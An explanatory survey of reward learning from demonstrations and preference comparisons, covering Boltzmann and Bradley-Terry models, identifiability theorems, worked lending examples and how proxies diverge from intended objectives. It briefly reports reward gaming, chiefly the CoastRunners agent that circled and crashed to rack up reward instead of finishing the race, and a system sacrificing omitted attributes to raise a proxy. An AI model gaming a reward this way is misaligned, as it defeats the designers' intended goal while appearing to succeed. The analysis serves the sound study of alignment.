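# Inferring Intended Objectives from Expert Demonstrations and from Preference Comparisons When the Specified Reward Is a Proxy

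## Intended objectives, proxies and the two kinds of data

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that works out what a system should aim for from what people do, either when they perform a task themselves or when they judge the results. It is needed because in reinforcement learning a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score, called a reward, that someone has to supply. This is easy in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as a win. It is harder for a bank that wants a fair lending rule, or a company that wants a chatbot to answer medical questions as a good doctor would, because experts in those fields respect limits that they have never written down and may not notice until someone breaks one.

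The *intended objective* is what the expert or designer wants the system to achieve, including any unwritten limits. A *proxy* is a reward, metric or constraint that stands in for the intended objective and can differ from it. The two often agree in testing, which leads designers to trust the proxy, and then diverge under new conditions. Muslimani and Taylor (2025) cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners as an example in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The goal was to finish the race as fast as possible, but the trained system collected the most reward by steering in circles while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats.

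Researchers try to recover the intended objective mainly from two kinds of data. A *demonstration* is an example of an expert doing the task. A *preference comparison* is a judgement of which of two outcomes is better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, which includes supervised fine-tuning of language models, also uses demonstrations but copies the expert's choices without inferring an objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes, and then train the system to score well.

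A learned reward is still a proxy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". Unlike a specified reward, however, a learned one is supported by evidence. How good that evidence is depends on the kind of data and on the algorithm's assumptions about the people who produced it.

### Policies, trajectories and constraints

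The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some *state* and takes an *action*, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* gives the probability of every action in every state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that results. A *reward function* attaches a number to each step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with a discount on later ones:

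return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught volunteers a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A trip of ten moves that picks up two coins and arrives has an undiscounted return of 42. Many tasks have only one step. Choosing a lending rule is a single decision, and most RLHF on language models also treats an answer to a prompt as one decision. In such cases the "trajectory" is just the chosen option, and its return is the value of that option.

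A *constraint* is a condition that a solution must meet while maximising a reward. For example, "approve both groups at the same rate" is a constraint, whereas "lose some points for every percentage point of difference" is a term in the reward, which a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh. An expert may have either in mind. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraints an expert obeys, usually taking the reward as known.

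### Two models of the expert

An algorithm can learn nothing from a demonstration until someone specifies how experts' choices depend on what they want. It would be simplest to assume that experts always choose the best option. They don't, so the standard models allow for mistakes and make costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. For demonstrations the model is

P(expert demonstrates d) = exp(β·R(d)) / Σ exp(β·R(d′))

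where R(d) is the value of option d under the expert's objective and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options d′ that the expert could have demonstrated, d among them. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. The number β says how reliably the expert picks well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Only differences in value count: an option that is worse than another by an amount δ is less likely by a factor of exp(βδ).

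In tasks with many steps, some researchers apply the formula to one action at a time. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models the expert as picking an action at each state with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the best expected return still available after that action. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

For comparisons the standard model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

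P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

If A and B are equally good, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's advantage over B grows. Fitting a reward model means adjusting the function R to maximise the probability of the judgements people gave.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the only thing known about an expert is that her choices fall short of the best available by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumption. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. β is zero when ε equals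 the average shortfall from choosing at random, and negative when ε is larger. The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default for someone who knows little about the expert, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

### Both kinds of data as choices

Jeon and colleagues' main proposal is that the two models are a single model. They treat a piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, approximately in line with the intended reward, and call this a *reward-rational choice*. Using the idea requires specifying the options and a "grounding" that translates each option into behaviour a reward function can score.

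The options in a comparison are the two trajectories on the screen, while those in a demonstration are all the trajectories the expert could have performed, which nobody displays or lists. The grounding is trivial in both cases because the options are already trajectories. Restricting the demonstration formula to two options gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

Grounding, which translates each option into robot behaviour, is less straightforward for other kinds of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing. "Off" translates into what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing translates into whatever the robot was about to do, so the choice is a comparison between two trajectories. Even a hand-written proxy can be treated as a choice, since its designer picked it over other possible rewards for the behaviour it produced in the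 training environments. Inverse reward design starts from this idea.

The algorithm then learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. Further feedback of any type is added by the same multiplication, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. When β is very large, the update reduces to a set of inequalities, because the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every other option in the set. A demonstration yields one inequality for each alternative the expert passed over, while a comparison yields one in total.

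### A lender with three rules

Suppose a lender can adopt any of three rules for deciding on loan applications, and values a rule at

accuracy − w × gap

where accuracy is the share of applicants the rule classifies correctly, the gap is the difference in approval rates between two groups, and w is the weight the lender puts on that difference. Nobody has written w down. It could be anything from 0 to 4.

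| Rule | Accuracy | Gap | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.5 | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A developer who uses accuracy as the objective in effect sets w to 0 and ends up with P. If the lender's true w is 1, P is the worst of the three.

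If an expert who shares the lender's values demonstrates Q, and we assume for now that she makes no mistakes, then Q must be at least as good as both P and R. Comparing Q with P gives 0.86 − 0.10w ≥ 0.90 − 0.20w, so w ≥ 0.4. Comparing Q with R gives 0.86 − 0.10w ≥ 0.80 − 0.05w, so w ≤ 1.2. This single demonstration narrows the range of possible values of w from a width of 4 to a width of 0.8.

If the expert instead sees only P and Q and says she prefers Q, this implies only that w ≥ 0.4. The upper bound stays at 4, so nine-tenths of the original range remains possible.

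The expert's demonstration of Q is equivalent to two comparisons, "Q over P" and "Q over R", but it doesn't show how P and R rank against each other, because she rejected both. Asking her to compare P and R directly provides that ranking. If she prefers R, then 0.80 − 0.05w ≥ 0.90 − 0.20w, so w ≥ 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. Together with the demonstration, this leaves a range from 0.67 to 1.2. If she preferred P instead, the range would be 0.4 to 0.67. Repeating the demonstration with these three rules would not supply this bound, because an error-free expert would pick Q every time whether w were 0.5 or 1.

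The missing information matters if circumstances change. If a regulator banned one of the data fields that Q relies on, the expert with w = 0.5 would switch to P, and the expert with w = 1 would switch to R. A system that had learned only from demonstrations of Q would have no basis for choosing between P and R.

The inference also depends on the form of the objective. The expert might instead take the most accurate rule whose gap stays within some limit, with no exchange rate between accuracy and fairness. Her demonstration of Q would then show that the limit is at least 0.10 and below 0.20, and there would be no w to estimate.

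Larger simulations show much the same difference between the two kinds of data. Jeon and colleagues used eight grid-world environments, four for learning and four for testing, and a simulated expert whose reward depended on three colour features. Over ten rounds of questions, averaged across 50 different true rewards, demonstrations ruled out candidate rewards quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons took longer but ended up more precise. An algorithm that could use either kind started with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. It reached lower regret (return lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one) than demonstrations alone could, and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, likewise found that five demonstrations constrained a grid-world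 reward more than five comparisons did, though they prove that unlimited comparisons constrain the reward more than unlimited demonstrations.

### What happens when the expert errs

Both calculations for the lender assumed a faultless expert. If we add noise back, with w = 1 and β = 50, the expert demonstrates Q about 60% of the time, R about 37% and P about 3%. She is still careful, since her average loss is roughly half a percentage point of accuracy. But when she demonstrates R, an algorithm that assumes she is faultless will infer that w is at least 1.2, which excludes the true value of 1.

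After one demonstration of Q, the inequalities would exclude w = 0 and w = 2, but the full formula leaves both possible. If all values of w are equally likely beforehand, w = 0.8 becomes between five and six times as probable as either. Noise also makes R appear about twelve times as often as P over many demonstrations, which reveals that the expert ranks R above P. A perfect demonstrator could never disclose this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the general point that recovering someone's full preferences requires some sign of how they rank the options that are not best.

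All this depends on β being right and on errors being random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard practice is to fix one β as a measure of overall noisiness. But a cognitive bias pushes many judgements in the same direction, so it is not random noise. The paper proposes varying β so that less trustworthy judgements count for less. The Boltzmann model is also an odd description of limited human reasoning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a person could follow the formula exactly only by first estimating the value of every option perfectly.

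### Getting the options wrong

An algorithm that learns from demonstrations may also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing from. Suppose the lender's expert has w = 2 and would have picked R, but nobody told her that R existed, so she demonstrates Q. An algorithm that assumes she considered all three rules infers that w is at most 1.2.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, the expert considers only routes that end at the goal, all of which are poor. The robot assumes the expert also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava altogether, so it ends up with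 badly wrong beliefs about the reward.

Freedman and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, a mismatch between the expert's real set of options and the assumed set does no damage on average, because the helpful and harmful cases cancel out. The worst results came when the best option was in the assumed set but not the real one, and the real set also had options that the assumed one lacked. Losses there could be ten times the largest they saw in the neighbouring types of mismatch, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Comparisons are much less exposed to this problem because the person is shown both options. But they lack what Jeon and colleagues see as the cleverness of demonstrations, which is that the expert searches through a huge set of possibilities that no one could have shown her.

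The size of that set is also a practical problem, because the denominator of the demonstration formula sums over every possible behaviour. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that this sum is hard to handle when the space is very large and the reward is not a simple weighted sum. They instead use observable trajectories, assuming only that the expert's demonstration is better than those the system has produced so far.

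Learning from comparisons also depends on what the value R(A) is assumed to stand for when people judge short clips of a longer task. Most work takes it to be the reward collected within the clip. In the delivery game, one clip can show a vehicle collecting more points while another shows a vehicle making the best possible moves towards the destination. People who judge by points will prefer the first clip, while people who judge by *regret*, the distance from optimal play, will prefer the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong basis will misinterpret their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report earlier findings that regret fits human judgements better. In their own experiment, displaying either quantity beside the clips moved people's answers towards it, even though the rewards in the game stayed the same. People's comparisons therefore depend on how the question is presented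 as well as on the objective.

### Kinds of evidence

A theorem can show what a given kind of data would reveal if experts behaved as the model assumes. For example, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. Experiments with simulated experts can check an algorithm's answer against a known true reward, but those experts are usually programmed to follow the assumed model. Testing the model itself requires human participants, and Muslimani and Taylor found that fewer than half of 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 had tried their algorithms on people other than the authors. Training experiments on language models show how a method affects a realistic system, but success is often measured with another proxy. Observing deployed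 models can show that they depart from the intended objective in practice, but seldom which part of the training caused it.

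## What unlimited and limited data can identify in theory

Two different rewards can produce exactly the same data. More data of the same kind will then never distinguish them, and an algorithm that chooses one does so because of its own defaults. The *identifiability* of an objective is how precisely unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. This limits what any algorithm can learn from that kind of data. One kind of data can determine the objective more precisely than another when both are unlimited, yet do worse in a test with only a few examples.

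Skalse and colleagues treat each type of data as a function that takes a reward and returns the data an expert with that reward would produce. Rewards that produce the same data form a group. Unlimited data can identify the group that contains the expert's reward, but not which reward in the group it is. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group would give the same result in the intended application. For example, a developer who only wants optimal behaviour in one environment can pick any reward in the group if they all have the same optimal actions there.

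### What demonstrations leave open

An expert who never errs reveals which actions are best in the states she visits, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. Skalse and colleagues prove that if she takes every optimal action some of the time, her behaviour determines the reward only up to transformations that keep the same optimal actions. Without that assumption, the actions she avoids might be as good as the ones she takes, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

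A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals more, because the frequency of her mistakes depends on what they cost her. Two kinds of change to the reward still make no difference to her behaviour. One is *potential shaping*, which attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 in one corridor and 0 elsewhere. Entering the corridor adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, all these changes cancel except a term for the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory from that state.

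The other change is *redistribution over successor states*. If an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, rewards of 6 for sun and 4 for rain average 5, and so do rewards of 10 and 0. An expert who maximises expected return behaves the same under either pair of rewards.

Economists encountered the same problem earlier in models of people's sequential decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a state-dependent potential, "regardless of how rich the data is".

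Both ambiguities matter less in one-step tasks such as choosing a lending rule. If each rule has a definite value, there are no successor states to redistribute reward over, and shaping only adds the same constant to every rule. Unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert then reveal all the differences in value, as would unlimited noisy comparisons. But measuring those differences may take a great deal of data. If the lender's expert has w = 1 and β = 500, she will demonstrate rule R about once in 150 attempts, but rule P only about once in ten trillion. If R appears occasionally and P never does, we can tell that she ranks R above P, but estimating how much worse P is from its frequency would take trillions of demonstrations.

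### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones

Comparisons do best in Skalse and colleagues' analysis when people may compare any two fragments of a trajectory and make Boltzmann-distributed errors. In that case unlimited data fix the reward of every transition that can actually happen. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If people prefer the step with probability p, its reward is

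R = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

This depends on being very flexible about which comparisons people are asked to make, and few studies ask whether one step is better than nothing. If people only compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change their answers. It can still change the best behaviour in a task that can end early, because a bonus for every step can make continuing better than finishing.

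Perfect comparisons between outcomes reveal less, because they show only how a person ranks them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to one person and 1, 0.2 and 0 to another. Both rank them in the same order, so if neither makes mistakes, they will answer every question about a pair of outcomes identically. But they would choose differently under uncertainty. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.5 to both, so the first person would take the middle outcome over the gamble, and the second would take the gamble.

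With noise, their answers differ. At β = 5, the first person picks the best outcome over the middle one 73% of the time, because the two are close in value, and picks the middle one over the worst 98% of the time. For the second person, these percentages are reversed. Anyone who knows the formula and β can calculate the gaps in value from these percentages. If β is unknown, they can still calculate the ratio of the gaps, which is enough to determine whether each person prefers the gamble.

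| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to act optimally in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a faultless expert | Every change that keeps the same optimal actions | Yes |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states | Yes |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen | Yes |
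| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except the order and which rewards are zero | Not always |

Whether noise helps depends on its form. If people chose the worse option 10% of the time however large the gap, both people in the example would choose the better option 90% of the time on every pair, and the percentages would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that many kinds of decision noise lack the property that makes Boltzmann noise informative. The argument also needs many independent judgements of each pair, because the percentages can't be estimated if people remember their last answer and repeat it.

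A developer who doubts the Boltzmann formula can ask about gambles directly. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between probability distributions over whole trajectories determine the return up to its scale and an added constant. In the example, asking each person to choose between the middle outcome and the even gamble would distinguish the two people without any assumption about their errors.

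### A few queries and unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues studied experts who make no mistakes. In their grid world with two features, a reward is a pair of weights, and each piece of feedback rules out some of the pairs. They measured ambiguity by the share of possible pairs that remained. With five queries for each type of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest share. A single demonstration left only a narrow region of possible weights, because it shows the expert's choice in every state the expert passes through.

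With unlimited queries, comparisons outperform demonstrations, but the experiments did not reach that point. Larian and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random samples for each. Demonstrations did better on average throughout, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 queries. The compared trajectories were chosen at random, so the result may understate how well carefully chosen comparisons can perform. Narrower problems, including fair clustering and fairness metrics, have better guarantees for small amounts of data.

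The theoretical result is that the set of rewards consistent with all comparisons is strictly smaller than the set consistent with all demonstrations. A demonstration shows only that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as the alternatives, and comparisons can show this too. Comparisons can also rank two inferior trajectories against each other, which faultless demonstrations never do.

The second step fails if there are only two trajectories. Suppose A is better than B. The expert demonstrates A, which shows that A is at least as good as B, and the only possible comparison shows the same thing, so the two sets of rewards are equal. Larian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming in their appendix that there is at least one ranking the demonstrations do not already imply. A third trajectory isn't always enough. If a route is worth w for each coin it collects, an expert who chooses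 three coins over two or one shows that w isn't negative, which already implies that two coins are at least as good as one. In the lender example the inequality is strict, because the expert's choice of Q doesn't determine the order of P and R.

The proposition also treats a demonstration as a set of comparisons between trajectories. This suits the deterministic environments in the experiments, but in a stochastic environment a demonstration can be more informative than that. Suppose the two people from the previous example can choose between an action that leads to the middle outcome and one that leads to a 50/50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes. One demonstration from each person would show whether they value the middle outcome above or below 0.5, which no number of error-free comparisons among the three outcomes could show.

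In this environment, neither kind of data is better. Someone with values 1, 0.8 and 0 and someone with values 0, 0.8 and 1 both take the middle outcome, so the demonstration cannot tell them apart, but a single comparison of the first and last outcomes can. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces ambiguity when each can separate rewards that the other cannot. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and that data from several environments may help more.

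### When one environment is not enough

Larian and colleagues prove that feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, no matter how much feedback there is. The rewards in their theorem are weighted sums of features, such as how many lava squares a route touches. People's choices provide evidence about a feature's weight only if the available routes differ in that feature. If every route to the goal crosses exactly one lava square, two experts who differ only in how much they dislike lava will demonstrate the same routes and answer every comparison the same way.

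The general proof starts from the feature differences between all pairs of trajectories in the first environment. If a change to the weights is perpendicular to all of these differences, it does not affect any of the expert's judgements there. But a second environment may have a pair of trajectories whose feature difference lies partly in the direction of that change. A large enough change of weights along this direction will reverse the expert's judgement of that pair without affecting her judgements in the first environment.

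The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose that every rule available for the first population had a gap of 0.10. Each would be worth its accuracy minus 0.10w, so w would lower them all equally, and the expert would always prefer the most accurate. The value of w could still be anything from 0 to 4. The lender then starts serving a second population, for which there are two rules:

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap | Value if w = 0.9 | Value if w = 1.1 |
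|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.772 | 0.748 |
| T | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.769 | 0.751 |

S is better than T if w is below 1 and worse if w is above 1. Nothing observed in the first population helps determine which is the case. If w were 4, choosing S would be as bad as losing nine percentage points of accuracy.

The original rules P, Q and R had different gaps, so comparing them gives more information about w. A full error-free ranking of Q first, R second and P last puts w between about 0.67 and 1.2. This range includes 1, so the choice between S and T remains open, although the wrong choice now loses at most one percentage point. Strictly, Larian and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because P, Q and R already vary in both accuracy and gap, so no direction is missing. The ambiguity remains because three rules provide only a few thresholds for w, and error-free answers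 show only which side of each threshold w is on.

Noisy choices would distinguish the two experts in the second case but not the first. If β is 50, an expert with w = 0.9 prefers Q to R about 68% of the time, and an expert with w = 1.1 does so about 56% of the time. In the first case, all the gaps are equal, so the two experts give the same percentages on every pair.

Asking about S and T directly would also work, but close decisions take many noisy answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better. At β = 50, it takes at least 145 answers about S and T to tell an expert with w = 0.9 from one with w = 1.1 with at most a 5% chance of error either way, while a faultless expert would need to give only one.

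Rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can also have different expected values when the environment's behaviour changes. In the earlier example, rewards of 6 and 4 for sun and rain are indistinguishable from 10 and 0, or from −45 and 55, when sun and rain are equally likely. If the chance of sun rises to 90%, these pairs average 5.8, 9 and −35. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, for any target value, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives an action that expected value. A system that learned from behaviour in the first environment therefore has no guarantee of performing well in the second.

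This strong result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Potential shaping can still cause errors. Suppose an algorithm has learned a bonus for pushing a door and an equal penalty in the room behind it. The two cancel in the original building. If the door leads somewhere else in the next building, the system gets the bonus without the penalty and will push the door for no good reason. Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid both problems for any transition that was possible in the first environment, provided the strong assumptions behind that theorem hold.

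Larian and colleagues tested how much the choice of environment matters. They sampled 200 small grid layouts and found that the set of rewards consistent with optimal behaviour was narrow in some and wide in others. Their teaching algorithm first selects environments whose constraints complement each other, then selects feedback within them. They evaluated it on 50 six-by-six grid worlds with a shared reward, holding out 10 for testing. The algorithm reached zero regret on the held-out worlds with every type of feedback, while random selection with the same number of queries did much worse. With demonstrations, it needed only 4.3 environments on average.

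The teacher in these experiments knew the true reward and used it to choose the feedback, so the results show how little data could be enough. A developer who doesn't know the objective would probably need more. The results also show that random comparisons can be inefficient. In a second set of environments, emergency stops were more informative than random comparisons because the stops came just before the lava, while randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

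### Goals and mistakes of planning

All these theorems assume that the algorithm is given a correct model of how the expert turns her goals into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and produces behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

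Suppose the lender's expert demonstrates P, the most accurate rule and the one with the largest gap. She may care only about accuracy, or she may care a great deal about equal treatment but have forgotten to check the two groups' approval rates. She may even want the least accurate rule and be so bad at finding it that she picks the most accurate one. Each explanation combines a different reward with a different planner, and all three predict her choice.

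Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, since a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever a system does without knowing the reward, there is a possible reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

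It might seem that the observer could just choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they construct three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person gets a reward for each action that matches the observed behaviour, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
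- The person gets a penalty for each such action, and the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

None of these explanations is useful to a system that is supposed to help the person. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which the person wants the exact opposite things and plans in the exact opposite way, and which needs a program of about the same length.

### Replies to the impossibility result

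Armstrong and Mindermann show that the useless explanations are short, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is longer. This conjecture is the weakest part of their argument. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for separating goals from biases. These reasons suggest that the sensible explanation is long, but they don't show that something shorter produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is itself intricate, and the shortest program for it might work by representing a person's goals and how they plan.

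The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists every event in order, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is limited, though, because a system that acts on someone's goals depends on separating them exactly from the person's mistakes, while predicting the next event doesn't depend on where we draw the line between laws and starting conditions. The mirror image remains a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a planner that minimises costs is no more complicated than one that maximises benefits.

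Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to err. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It requires β to be positive, which makes better options always more likely and so excludes the mirror image.

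*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier theoretical work on how wrong assumptions about people's behaviour affect reward inference. One result is that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if people take the best action most often. Another is that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

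Schwarzer and colleagues propose collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. They prove that with enough data the predictions are as accurate as the behaviour allows, even if people are very bad at the task, as long as they behave in the same way in new tasks. In simulated robot tasks, the method worked with arbitrarily poor demonstrations. But it needs tasks with known objectives, which are easy to arrange for moving a robot arm but hard to arrange for experts whose limits nobody has written down. It also assumes that people will err in the same way when the objective is unknown, which is a normative assumption.

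Economists sometimes take people's goals as known and infer their beliefs from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win and inferred what they believed about their serves. The paper notes that behaviour identifies neither rewards nor beliefs without further restrictions, and that experiments that change people's environment may help.

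In the lending example, an obvious experiment is to show the expert the approval rates for both groups and see whether she still chooses P. If she switches to Q, most observers would conclude that she cared about the gap all along and had overlooked it. That conclusion is sensible, but it assumes that better information brings people's choices closer to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may think she has the better hand and want his money, or think she has the worse hand and want him to win. Most people could tell which by seeing how she plays when she knows his cards, because they already assume a great deal about how humans behave.

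### Whether comparisons escape the problem

Preference comparisons, like other behaviour, cannot in principle separate what a person wants from how well they choose. A person who always picks the option they like less gives the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences and perfect judgement. But comparisons leave less room for error because the expert doesn't have to find a good option or carry it out. Her answers can still contain mistakes of attention and judgement, but not of search or execution.

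Xing shows what such mistakes do to the inference. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another are

η + β × (difference in value)

where β is how much attention the person pays to this particular pair and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. Both can vary from pair to pair. Xing proves that unlimited answers cannot separate value, attention and default. For any set of values, some choice of defaults fits the data perfectly. Even with no defaults, the data fit any set of values that ranks each pair the way the majority did.

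This undermines the earlier argument about noise. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 0.2 and 0 to a person. They find the best and middle outcomes hard to tell apart, so β is 1.25 for that pair. The difference between the middle and worst outcomes is obvious, so β is 20 for that pair, and it is 5 for the best and worst. They will prefer the best outcome to the middle one 73% of the time and the middle one to the worst 98% of the time. For all three pairs, these probabilities match those of someone with values 1, 0.8 and 0 and a constant β of 5. An algorithm that assumes constant attention will therefore learn the wrong values and choose the middle outcome over a gamble the person would have preferred.

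Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank options in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. With one setting of the attention levels, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But a standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

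This kind of failure can be detected because it violates the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds for A over B and for B over C add up to the log-odds for A over C. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an expected 2.5% from sampling noise alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). No single score per model can account for these votes. However, the misfit was small, and it was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, since the votes also come from different people and prompts. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the inferred values are correct, since the person with values 1, 0.2 and 0 would pass it perfectly.

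Other evidence about a judgement, such as how long it took, may help where more answers would not. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time contained some. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times might therefore help to distinguish a genuine tie from an important difference that people failed to notice, although judging angles is much simpler than judging a medical answer or a lending rule.

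## When a proxy stops tracking the intended objective

A proxy can agree with the intended objective in every test its designer runs and still lead to bad results later. It may omit something the designer cares about, which the system sacrifices to score higher on what the proxy does measure. The population or environment may change, so that a rule that used to favour good outcomes no longer does. Or the system may search so widely for high scores that it finds the few options whose proxy scores are far too high. Many real failures involve more than one of these problems, but it helps to consider them separately because each has its own remedy.

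### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives the system a proxy that mentions only some of them. Resources are scarce, so the system eventually has to lower some attributes to raise others. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with

true value = √a + √b, where a + b = 8

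and the proxy counts only a. The square roots mean that each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The system starts at a = 2 and moves resources from b to a:

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.86 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 |

Following the proxy raises the true value at first. A small increase in a initially raises it at a rate of about 0.35 per unit, while the matching decrease in b lowers it at a rate of only about 0.20. The two rates are equal at a = 4, and every later transfer from b to a lowers the true value. By a = 6, the whole gain is gone. A designer who stopped testing at a = 4 would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

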